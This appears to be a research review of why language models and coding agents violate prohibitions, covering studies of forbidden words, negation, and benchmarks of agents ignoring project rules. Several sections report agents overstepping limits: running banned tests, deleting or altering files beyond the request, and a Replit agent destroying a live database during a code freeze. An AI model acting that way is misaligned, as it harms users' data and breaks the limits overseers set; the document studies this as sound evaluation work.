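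Most of the zero refusal counts in the contribution study occurred because the agent had not read the rule. That does not explain why agents refused in only three of 116 runs when the ban was in AGENTS.md. It also does not explain why Sonnet 5 had trouble with the prohibitive sentence, since that sentence was in the same place in the file as the direct one.

That result is the best evidence that wording alone can matter, at least for some models. It suggests that replacing the ban in the sorting request with "write the sort with your own loops" might make little difference to Opus 5 but a large difference to Sonnet 5. The difference could also be small for both, because "do not use sorted()" is short, ordinary, and much easier to read than the sentence Sonnet 5 failed to follow.

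## What happens inside a model told not to produce a word

There are two main explanations for why a model produces a word it was told not to use. One is priming. A prompt that forbids `sorted()` has to contain the word "sorted", which may make the word more likely to appear in the answer. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) compares this to the way people think of a pink elephant when told not to. The other is override, in which the ban makes the word less likely, but the word was so likely by default that it remains the most likely choice.

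Comparing two probabilities distinguishes priming from override. Let $P_0$ be the baseline probability that the model produces the word when nothing forbids it, and $P_1$ the probability when the prompt contains the ban. Suppose $P_1$ for `sorted` is 0.6. If $P_0$ was 0.2, the ban made the word more likely, which is priming. If $P_0$ was 0.99, the ban made the word less likely but not by enough, which is override.

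Researchers studied how models handle the word "not" before they studied bans. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) gave models unfinished sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" and counted completions that made them false, such as "medicine". Larger models made more of these errors than smaller ones. Errors rose sharply when the prompt first stated that an expectorant is a type of medicine, because the models tended to repeat the preceding text. This looks like priming, but these models had no instruction tuning. A second benchmark, *This is not a Dataset* (2023), has about 400,000 sentences. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models tested on it relied on superficial cues, and extra training helped but did not fully solve the problem.

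### Forbidding the obvious answer

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured both probabilities in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first version of the paper had serious errors, and Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version.

Each of the 2,500 prompts has a gap with one obvious answer, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___". The model has to answer in one word. In the second condition, the prompt also tells it not to use the expected word, here "bush". Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt in this condition, or 40,000 in all.

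The baseline probability covers every spelling of the word, with or without capitals or a leading space. If $c$ is the prompt without the ban and $S(X)$ the set of spellings of the word $X$, then

$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S(X)} P(s \mid c)\; P(\text{the word ends there} \mid c, s).$$

The last factor keeps a longer word that starts with the same letters, such as "bushes", from counting.

Rana fitted a curve to the violations:

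$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For a word with a baseline probability of 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. For a word with a baseline of 0.95, the expression is −0.33 and the predicted rate is about 42%. The table compares the curve with the observed rates.

| Baseline probability | Prompts | Observed violation rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
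|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

About 70% of all violations came from the bottom row. Even there, the ban had a large effect, since the model would otherwise have used the word nearly every time. The curve describes averages, and Rana notes that single prompts vary widely around it. The curve is also unreliable near zero, where it predicts violations in 5% of answers even for a word the model would never use. This could be a sign of priming, but it could equally result from the curve's shape, because a curve of this kind never reaches zero.

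Rana's sampling method considers only the most likely words, up to a combined probability of 90%. This lowers the measured rate, because a ban that reduces a word's probability to a few per cent will often eliminate it completely. The prompts probably raise the rate, because many of them have no good answer except the banned word. One asks for the chemical symbol for gold, and a model that may not write "Au" has to give a wrong or strained answer. By contrast, a model told not to use `sorted()` can still write many correct programs.

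### Following the word through the layers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions, such as those containing the ban. The feed-forward step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

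Rana first used the logit lens, a technique that applies this final conversion after each layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. In this part of the study, a prompt counts as a failure if the model's most likely answer breaks the ban, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The forbidden word gains probability only in the late layers, where failures also diverge from successes.

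The next step was to measure how much each part of a layer adds to the forbidden word's score. From layer 22 on, the feed-forward steps push towards the word. In layers 25 to 27, attention pushes against it. These are the average contributions in layer 27 for words with a baseline probability of at least 0.8, with the ban in the prompt:

| | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.7 | −1.2 |
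| Failures | +12.4 | −0.8 |

The total push towards the banned word is about 3.2 points higher when the model fails to avoid it than when it succeeds. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, that difference would multiply the odds of producing the word by about 24. Most of the difference is in the feed-forward step. Without the ban, the contributions are nearly identical in the two groups.

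These figures show where failures and successes differ, but not whether those differences cause the outcome. To test for causes, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures. Rana ran the model on each prompt with the ban, but at one layer replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one saved from the same prompt without the ban. If the word's probability changed, that layer's state carried some of the ban's effect.

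Replacing the state in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing, since later layers could still get information about the ban from elsewhere in the prompt. When the model had avoided the banned word, replacing the state raised the word's probability by 24 percentage points at layer 26 and 38 at layer 27. When the model had failed to avoid it, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 15 points, at layer 24. Replacing only one layer's attention output had much smaller effects.

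Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing its output restores the prediction the model makes without the ban. The 38-point increase therefore only measures how much the ban had lowered the word's probability. The swaps at earlier layers are better evidence, because later layers still process the replaced output.

The failures in this test were also unrepresentative. Rana drew them equally from all five ranges of baseline probability, although 70% of all failures are in the top range. A word with a baseline probability of 0.1 is rarely the model's most likely answer unless the ban has raised its probability, so a sample with many such words will make priming look common.

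### How many failures each explanation covers

The table divides all the prompts according to what the ban did to the word's probability.

| Effect of the ban | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by 10 points or less | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Lowered it by more than 10 points | 39.9% | 54.1% |

Priming therefore occurs in this model, and is twice as common in failures as in successes. But it occurs in only about a quarter of failures, and some of those cases may be spurious, because any increase in the word's probability counts as priming, however small, and Rana found that the same prompt can give slightly different probabilities from one batch to the next. Priming also usually didn't lead to a violation, since the word's probability rose in about 240 successes and 170 failures.

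Another 40% of failures fit the override explanation: the ban suppressed the word, but not enough to prevent it. In the remaining third, the ban had very little effect. This could be an extreme case of override, but it is equally consistent with the model barely processing the instruction.

Rana also tested a sign of priming based on attention, which was whether the model attends more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". It did so in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so this can't be why bans fail. Version 1 had relied on this sign to attribute 87.5% of violations to priming. The missing comparison with successes was one of several errors that Rana lists and corrects:

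- The measure of baseline probability added up overlapping spellings and capped the total at 1.
- The logit lens applied the model's final normalisation twice at the last layer.
- Activation patching reused a saved state that earlier swaps had altered.
- The confidence intervals treated answers to the same prompt as separate evidence.
- The prompts lacked the chat format that the model expects, and the batches had padding on the wrong side.
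- The failure types had no comparison rate among successes.
- A filter that should have removed words with a baseline below 0.2 was never applied.

The corrected study still covers only one fairly old model. Its comparison of failures with successes is also partly circular, as Rana acknowledges. A prompt counts as a failure because the banned word ranked highest, so the ban's effect will tend to look weak for that prompt.

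### Suppressing one answer and building another

To follow a ban, a model has to produce something else. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied how models get from "not Y" to an answer. They considered two possible mechanisms. Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could start with animals in general and make amphibians less likely, which they call suppression. Or it could form a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly favours mammals and other groups, which they call construction.

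One study tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without, and compared the scores each model gave to one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often not far enough for the right answer to score higher.

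Some of the errors came from attention in the middle-to-late layers, which promoted words merely associated with the topic, such as "bird" to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a". Zhou and colleagues call the attention heads responsible "shortcut heads" (attention heads are units that work in parallel within each layer). When they switched off attention from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They report the best layer for each model, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would with a layer chosen in advance. While one of the models, OLMo 2, was training, its accuracy on negated prompts dropped early and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcuts form early.

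In Llama-3.1-8B, early layers move information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. Attention around layer 14 then passes the result to the position where the answer will appear. For "not gas", this output favours the word "solid". Zhou and colleagues looked at the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed words in each of nine middle layers. In at least one of these layers, words related to "not Y" were among the most promoted for more than 80% of prompts, and words related to Y were among the most suppressed for more than 30%. They conclude that the model both constructs the meaning of "not Y" and suppresses Y, but relies more on construction. However, counting a single matching word in any of the nine layers is a lenient standard, and a language model judged the matches.

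Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) reached a different view in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them to rule out only that answer, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with Llama 3.1 8B at 71%. Among newer commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

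These questions are strange, and some of the repetitions may come from models treating the "not" as a mistake. But the pattern of failures matches Rana's. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer.

Yoon and colleagues traced three changes inside Gemma 3 12B that occur when the negation works. Some attention heads retrieve less of the original answer, others strengthen the general category, such as cities, and certain feed-forward neurons promote one member of that category, such as Paris. These neurons usually promote the same member whatever the original answer was. This works for a question about Spain, but if the question is about France, they promote the answer the model should avoid. Models repeated the original answer much more often in such cases.

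The same changes occur in failures, but more weakly. One head's attention to the part of the question that determines the answer ("Spain") fell from 36% to 9% in successes, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. When the researchers doubled the change in the selected neurons, the model stopped repeating itself in about 41% of the failures. This is good evidence that the correction was present but too small, though it leaves more than half of the failures unexplained.

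The two studies may disagree about construction because they tested different kinds of negation. "Not a gas" has an obvious counterpart in "solid", whereas "not Madrid" has hundreds of possible answers and no natural opposite. "Not `sorted()`" seems closer to "not Madrid". If a model does tend to replace `sorted()` with one particular substitute, it may well be `list.sort()`, which doesn't help when the prompt forbids both.

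### Training a larger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that the model already makes when it reads a negation and enlarges it until another answer wins. If $z(x)$ is the list of logits for the original question and $z(x^{\text{neg}})$ the list for the negated one, the training target is

$$\tilde z = z(x) + \beta\,[\,z(x^{\text{neg}}) - z(x)\,], \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

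The method uses the smallest $\beta$ at which some other token beats the original answer by a margin of $\alpha m$. $m$ is the original answer's lead over the runner-up when the question is asked without the negation, and $\alpha$ is a setting. The correction is therefore larger when the model is more confident in the original answer.

Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the original question, so $m = 4$. On the negated question, Madrid scores 8 and Paris 7. The scores have moved in the right direction, but the model would still answer Madrid. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Paris must outscore Madrid by 2 points. Doubling the change in each score achieves this, giving Madrid 6 and Paris 8. The model is then trained to match these adjusted scores on negated questions, with a penalty for any change on ordinary ones.

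The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B on questions from the five sources not used in training. A new answer is in the right category if, for example, it replaces one city with another. Variety measures how far the model avoids giving the same replacement every time.

| Training | Changed its answer | New answer in the right category | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
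| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The last two methods, which train the model away from the original answer, usually changed the answer, but often to something irrelevant. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model rely on a few stock replacements. ALiT avoided both problems and lowered the score on a set of general tests by only 0.4 points. ALiT is less effective when the original answer is also the model's most common replacement. In those cases, it raised the share of changed answers only from 34% to 40%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 19%.

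The general tests included IFEval, a set of checkable instructions that contains some bans on particular words. The researchers report only the average of four tests, so ALiT's effect on such bans is unknown. It is also unclear whether a model that learns not to answer "Madrid" to a negated question gets better at avoiding a function in a program.

### The white bear

In a well-known psychology experiment, people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to keep the thought away. In the strong form of this effect, called ironic rebound, trying to suppress a thought makes it more accessible. Two studies looked for something similar in language models.

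In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 prompts that name a topic, forbid the model to mention a word, and then add up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured the forbidden word's probability after the added text in nine open models and report that rebound consistently appears right after the ban, except in GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or none.

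The choice of baseline weakens this result. The main measure of rebound is

$$\Delta = \log_2 p(\text{word}) - \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $\log_2 p(\text{word})$ in prompts with the most added text. Those prompts contain the ban as well. A positive value therefore means that the word is likelier soon after the ban than long after it, which would probably also be true if the prompt had mentioned the word without forbidding it. The researchers also compared the ban with a neutral prompt, but that one leaves out the whole instruction, so it can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, had no instruction tuning and little reason to obey in the first place.

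Mann and colleagues then disabled attention heads one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and about 30% made it less likely. The heads that increased its probability most were in the middle layers. This opposition between heads need not be related to bans. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads that reduce the probability of words already in the text, and suggests that they may form to counter other heads that copy such words too readily.

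The later study, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026), has better controls. It covers 17 concepts, and each prompt comes in versions that ask for the concept, forbid it, forbid a description of it, forbid something unrelated, or don't mention it. For example, one prompt asks for a description of an arctic environment and adds "Do not mention white bear". The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B.

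The probes detected a forbidden concept much more strongly than one that the prompt never brought up, but less strongly than one the model was asked to include. Ironic rebound in its strong form would put the forbidden concept on top. The answers themselves showed no rebound at all:

| Instruction | Answers that name the concept |
|---|---|
| Include it | 48.3% |
| None | 10.0% |
| Do not mention something unrelated | 12.3% |
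| Do not mention it | 0% |

The ban brought the rate down from 10% to zero, whereas priming would have raised it. However, the paper says the researchers excluded answers containing the forbidden concept from their analyses of the bans. If they did this before counting, the zero would be meaningless, but they present it as a finding. The answers were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that left it out. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

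*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude models copied out a sentence after being told either to think about aquariums or not to think about them. Models told not to think about aquariums represented them less strongly than models told to, but still more strongly than unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer even when the model was told to think about aquariums, so it had practically no influence on the output.

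A model could hardly avoid a forbidden word without keeping some record of it, but that record causes trouble for methods that work directly on the model's internal state. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) describes attempts to make a model avoid a word by adding a vector (a list of numbers) derived from the instruction to exclude it. Many of these vectors gave a high score to the forbidden word itself. Subtracting the vector for "include this word" worked better.

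### From one word to a program

After a model writes `return` in a function that should return a sorted list, `sorted(` is a very likely continuation. If its baseline probability is 0.95, Rana's curve would predict a violation in about 42% of answers. That isn't far from some results for older models on code. In about a quarter of cases in the denial-prompting experiment, GPT-4 broke a ban on a technique it had just used.

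Newer models can do far better. In Tang's follow-up experiment, Claude Opus avoided f-strings in all nine runs. If f-strings had a baseline of 0.95 in those programs and the curve applied, the chance of nine clean runs in a row would be less than 1%. Under another ban, the model used `urllib.parse` in all nine runs. This could be a case of override, but nobody measured the baseline probability of `urllib.parse`. Stronger defaults may well be harder to suppress in newer models too, but the percentages clearly don't carry over.

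The internal evidence also comes almost entirely from small open models, because researchers need access to a model's weights to trace its layers. Most tests measure a single word that the model must produce immediately. A model writing a program has more opportunity to avoid a forbidden function, because starting a hand-written loop sharply lowers the baseline probability of `sorted` in the lines that follow.

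None of the experiments on internal mechanisms let the model reason in writing before it answered. A model that first writes "I'll use an insertion sort" has added a positive instruction to its own context, so its default becomes writing that sort rather than calling a built-in one. *Don't Say It!* reports that in the Taboo experiments, GPT-OSS-20B used forbidden words more often with its reasoning switched off.

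## Prohibitions given to coding agents in real repositories

When a model answers a single request, the ban and the code are usually only a few lines apart, but a coding agent may read dozens of files and run many commands before it reaches the step that a ban covers. The ban may be in a rule file that the agent loaded at the start, or in a contributor guide that it never opened. It may cover actions as well as code. The finished code may not show that an agent ignored "do not run the test suite", so a checker has to read the agent's command log.

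Long jobs also give an agent many chances to break a prohibition. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public logs of agents fixing bugs from SWE-bench and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, with averages from 2.0 to 18.7 for different combinations of agent and model. These agents clearly run tests by default, so banning test runs is a good way to check whether they obey a prohibition.

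### Told not to run the tests

Lin and colleagues gave three agents 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One version of the prompt said "Do not run pytest, unittest, or project test scripts" and added that the project's dependencies were not installed. (Pytest and unittest are Python's usual testing tools.) Other versions allowed one or three test runs, or set no restriction. The table gives the average number of times per task that each agent tried to run tests.

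| Agent | Tasks | No restriction | Budget of three | Budget of one | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 9.52 | 8.44 | 6.39 | 0.79 |
| | Verified | 8.60 | 7.34 | 6.11 | 0.76 |
| Codex | Lite | 3.43 | 2.65 | 1.24 | 0.00 |
| | Verified | 3.19 | 2.40 | 1.19 | 0.01 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 10.66 | 12.07 | 12.93 | 0.77 |
| | Verified | 11.47 | 9.50 | 11.01 | 0.00 |

The ban cut Claude Code's attempts by more than 90%, and Codex made one attempt in 200 tasks.

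The remaining attempts were concentrated in a few tasks. Claude Code made 79 attempts on the 100 Lite tasks. If these had been scattered at random, about 55 tasks would have had at least one, but only 18 did. Over both sets, it broke the ban in 34 of 200 tasks, about four or five times in each. OpenCode broke it in only seven tasks but made 11 attempts in each, as many as it averaged with no restriction. An agent that breaks this ban once therefore tends to keep breaking it. Calculations that treat every step as an independent risk would overstate the share of tasks with a violation and understate the number of violations in each of those tasks.

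Budgets worked much less well than bans. Claude Code tried to run tests more than six times per task when it had a budget of one. Some of those attempts failed because of missing software, but 4.5 per task did run tests. One likely reason is that an agent has to keep count under a budget but not under a ban. The prompt also encouraged the agent to use its budget by telling it that "unused budget is wasted opportunity", and the researchers treated the budget as a guideline. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to the agents, though Codex stayed close to its budget under the same prompt.

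It is also unclear how much of the compliance was due to the ban. The prompt gave the agents a practical reason not to run tests, since tests rarely work without a project's dependencies. Keeping the ban but installing the dependencies would have separated the two effects. The count may also miss some violations, because it covers only calls to testing tools, while the ban included the project's own test scripts.

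The paper reports that between 70% and 78% of Claude Code's forbidden attempts reached the testing stage, and that nearly half of all its attempts returned a clear pass or fail. These figures contradict the paper's claim elsewhere that the forbidden attempts failed because of the missing dependencies and gave no useful feedback. If the agent used the test results to improve its fix, the ban would look less harmful than it was.

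To check, the researchers reran Claude Code on the 100 Verified tasks with the test commands disabled. It solved 63 tasks, compared with 64 under the written ban and 67 with no restriction. The forbidden test runs apparently made little difference to its success. The four-task gap between disabled commands and no restriction could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a small real loss. The paper doesn't report how often the agent tried the disabled commands, so the rerun is evidence about the value of testing, not about obedience.

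This ban lowered the share of tasks that the two commercial agents solved by an average of only 1.25 percentage points, and it cut Claude Code's running time roughly in half. The agents could obey it by simply not taking an action, so the high compliance may not carry over to bans that require a substitute, such as the one on `sorted()`.

### Project rules that the agent has to find

In most repositories, nobody repeats the project's rules in the prompt. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh et al., 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark built from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 separate rules and wrote a checker for each of the 823 that were mandatory and could be checked automatically.

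Each checker in SWE-CC selects whatever the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made, and then decides whether each item obeys the rule. If the checker selects nothing, the rule counts as neither followed nor broken. The checkers grade only work that the agent is responsible for, which matters for bans because a repository may already contain what the rule forbids.

Truong and colleagues gave 500 bug-fixing tasks to four models in two open-source agents, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. They either put the address of the project's rules in the prompt and told the agent to read them before starting, or put all the rules in a local file. With only the address, agents broke an average of 43.1% of the rules that applied and could be graded, ranging from 36% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent. With the local file, the average was about 34%.

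The averages hide large differences between kinds of rule. These are the compliance rates in OpenHands:

| Subject of the rule | Address only | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions made with AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Pull requests and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
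| Specialised changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |

Much of the compliance in the middle column can't be a response to the rules, because the agents had seldom seen them. They tried to open the documentation in 28.9% of runs and obtained any of its text in only 12.6%. They still followed 84% of the style rules, presumably because those rules describe how models write Python anyway. Supplying the text hardly changed the result.

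Rules about commits are different because projects disagree about them. Django's convention is to write the commit summary in the past tense and end it with a full stop, while most projects do the opposite. Django also requires an issue number in the message, while Flask forbids one. An agent can't satisfy both projects by habit. Supplying the rules raised compliance by 27 points, so the main problem was that the agent didn't know them.

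SWE-CC doesn't report a separate violation rate for prohibitions. It labels both "must" and "must not" rules as "must", but it records which rules got that label because they forbid something, so readers could estimate the rate from the released data.

The 43.1% violation rate also depends heavily on a small group of rules. Only 37 of the 823 rules concern contributions made with AI, but they apply to nearly every task. Multiplying the number of graded checks in each category by its violation rate suggests that these rules account for about 40% of all violations. Without them, the overall rate would be about a third. Eighteen checks, most of them in this category, are impossible for an agent to pass on its own because they require something from a human contributor, such as a person's statement that they have read and understood the change.

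Another main finding is that half the violations happened while the agent was working and were not visible in what it submitted. These would include violations of bans on actions, but they also include violations of many rules about disclosing the use of AI, so the figure doesn't show that agents often take forbidden actions.

Two annotators inspected 150 of the checkers, and the results suggest that about 87% of the full set encode their rule correctly. The most common dispute was about checkers that applied a rule too broadly, which would cause false alarms. Nobody corrected the faulty checkers after the audit. But about a third of the checkers need no approximation, and using only those changed the compliance rates by less than five points.

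### Stated bans and unstated limits

An agent can also do things that nobody requested or prohibited. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents very short instructions, averaging about 19 tokens, for tasks such as completing a function, deleting a file or running some code, and then checked for changes beyond the request.

When the task was only to run or test a function, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 left new files behind in 79% of cases and changed existing ones in 8.5%. OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed existing files in 30% of cases. On tasks that involved moving or deleting files, smolagents with GPT-5 deleted something it shouldn't have in 24% of cases.

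The prompts didn't state these limits, so the agents weren't violating a prohibition. Some of the actions were hardly misbehaviour either. Half of the tasks in the first group asked the agent to test a function, and the researchers accepted that this might require a separate test file, so some of the new files were probably reasonable. Some of the deletions were mistakes about which file to remove. In one kind of task, agents had to find a file that didn't belong in its folder, and they sometimes skipped the analysis and picked the wrong one.

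In an experiment from the same paper, the researchers added 12 explicit rules to the prompts of two agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rules included instructions not to modify unrelated files and not to create or delete files unless the task required it. The table gives the share of cases with each problem.

| Problem | smolagents, no rules | smolagents, with rules | OpenHands, no rules | OpenHands, with rules |
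|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created unrequested files | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Changed unrelated files | 5.3% | 4.8% | 15.2% | 10.7% |
| Deleted files without being asked | 3.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed the software environment needlessly | 6.5% | 8.3% | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Did not do the task as instructed | 32.1% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 46.9% |

According to Do and colleagues, better prompting can't solve these problems, because agents have the necessary knowledge but misuse their tools. The smolagents results fit that view, but in OpenHands the rules reduced three of the problems by about a third. The figures for the software environment are doubtful for both agents because they come from a model judge. The judge agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample, but nearly all of that sample contained no violations, and the two hardly ever identified the same violations (kappa was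 slightly below zero).

The rules were also vague. An agent told to create files only "when necessary to complete the task" can create a file without clearly breaking the rule. The ban on running tests named the tools it covered, which left the agent less to decide, and it reduced attempts far more. The wording may not explain the difference, though, because the two studies used different models and forbade different things.

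The distinction between stated and unstated limits also matters in reports of serious damage. In July 2025, an agent made by the software-building service Replit destroyed the data in a live database during a code freeze, a period when changes to a system are forbidden. The AI Incident Database entry, which Truong and colleagues cite, describes the agent's commands as unauthorised. Do and colleagues cite a 2026 *Business Insider* story in which a founder said that an agent from the coding tool Cursor had deleted his company's database. Do and colleagues don't mention any instruction that the agent disobeyed, so only the Replit agent clearly broke a prohibition.

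A single incident can't show how often agents break a freeze, but it does show why an average compliance rate is a poor measure of the danger. SWE-CC would count a commit message in the wrong tense and a forbidden deletion as one violation each. A maintainer can correct the message in seconds but may have no way to recover the data. The usual check of the agent's work before accepting it doesn't prevent this loss, because the data is gone before there is anything to check.

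### Forbidden options, libraries and dependencies

ANCHOR, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, divides its 2,836 constraints into 78 types, several of which are bans. Only one constraint forbids a tool outright, while 36 forbid a command option, such as the one that skips pre-commit checks, and 11 forbid a library. Another 27 restrict how the code uses types, for example by banning Python's `Any`, which effectively turns off type checking for a value. The paper doesn't give compliance rates for each constraint type.

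Across ten broad categories of constraints, those with the most bans had the highest average scores. Constraints on dependencies and builds averaged 72.4%, and 41 of the 49 restrict adding new dependencies. Security and dangerous operations came next at 68.7%, with 38 of 49 constraints concerning destructive commands or special privileges. Limits on the scope of a change averaged 66.6%, while constraints on the final report, which mostly require the agent to do something, averaged 41.0%. These averages cover seven models, each run in two agents.

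Zhu and colleagues explain that many of the constraints in the top categories are local prohibitions, which a cautious agent often satisfies without special effort. An agent that gives up early can satisfy them too, since it is unlikely to have added a dependency, for example, and the systems in this comparison completed only 23% to 38% of the tasks. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents pay more attention to bans than to requirements.

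The scores are surprisingly low given that fixing a bug rarely requires a new dependency or a destructive command. Roughly three in ten checks in these two categories failed. Some of the failures may be judging errors, and with only 49 constraints in each category, a few badly worded ones could noticeably change the scores.

A language model labelled the apparent reason for each failure. For constraints on workflow and testing, the most common label was that the agent hadn't noticed the constraint. For limits on scope, it was that the agent had prioritised something else. If that is right, agents override instructions such as "change only this file" more often than they miss them, and repeating the limit might help less than explaining why it matters. But the labels are guesses based on the constraint and the judge's comments, and the labelling model had no direct evidence of why the agent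 acted as it did.

### Over a long session

A coding agent that obeys a ban at first may break it later in the session. In MTAC-IFBench, a multi-turn benchmark by Wen and colleagues, compliance with individual constraints fell over the session for all 11 models. Between the first two turns and turns nine and ten, it fell from 85.8% to 76.1% for GLM-5.2, from 82.4% to 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 81.6% to 58.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the sixth turn, most of the models had no turn in which they met every constraint.

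Forgetting is only one possible cause. The user can add constraints in each turn, so an agent may have more to follow later. Only the longer projects reach turns nine and ten, and those projects may be harder. The codebase has also grown by then, so any rule that applies to all of it is harder to follow.

Rules in the project's policy file, such as CLAUDE.md, are a fairer test because they are in place before the first turn. Compliance with them declined much less than compliance with the user's own instructions. Wen and colleagues conclude that important constraints are safer in the file. The result fits that advice but doesn't test it directly, because the researchers didn't put the same rule in the file for some sessions and in a message for others. The constraints in the file also differed from those in the messages and may have been easier to follow.

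Agents had the most trouble when the user replaced an earlier instruction. They followed these changes less often than new constraints, probably because the old instruction was still in the conversation. The finding covers all kinds of constraints, but it is a particular concern for bans the user adds late in a conversation. Suppose a user accepts code that calls `sorted()` in the second turn and forbids the function in the sixth. By then the conversation contains working examples of the forbidden call, and the agent has to remove the existing calls from the project and avoid writing new ones.

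## What makes models respect a prohibition

Clearer wording, reasoning before the answer and extra training can make a violation less likely, but the model can still use the forbidden function. Software outside the model can enforce the prohibition by rejecting an answer, blocking a word or removing the function, but only against violations its designer thought of.

### Changing the wording

A user who wants code that sorts a list without `sorted()` can name a replacement algorithm ("write an insertion sort") or list what the code may use ("use only loops, comparisons and assignments"). Neither prompt has to mention `sorted()`. Naming the replacement gives the model a method to start with.

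Anthropic's guide to its current models, *Prompting best practices*, still recommends positive wording. Its example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with "Your response should be composed of smoothly flowing prose paragraphs." Anthropic gives no test results for this advice and doesn't follow it strictly, since a longer sample prompt on the same subject includes "DO NOT use ordered lists".

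OpenAI is less wary of constraints. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired result and "what constraints matter", and warns that older prompts often over-specify the process. For ChatGPT users, the company recommends one or two hard rules rather than a script of every step, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*. A sample prompt for GPT-6 Astra, which TechFeed quotes, pairs a positive instruction to write clear paragraphs with a negative one to avoid nested lists in most cases.

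Some of this advice has at least indirect evidence behind it, mostly from experiments covered earlier.

| Advice | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say what to do, not what to avoid | a comment rule and a word-count rule, each worded both ways | large gain for Claude Sonnet 5 on the first; on the second, the exact sentence mattered more than the negation |
| Give a reason for the rule | the comment rule with and without a reason | 22 points lower for Sonnet 5, 14 higher for gpt-oss-120b, almost no change for Claude Opus 5 |
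| Keep the unwanted thing out of the prompt | Taboo with and without the forbidden words in the prompt | naming and forbidding them raised Gemma 3 4B's compliance from 34% to 91% |
| Set a few hard limits instead of scripting steps | none that isolates it | – |

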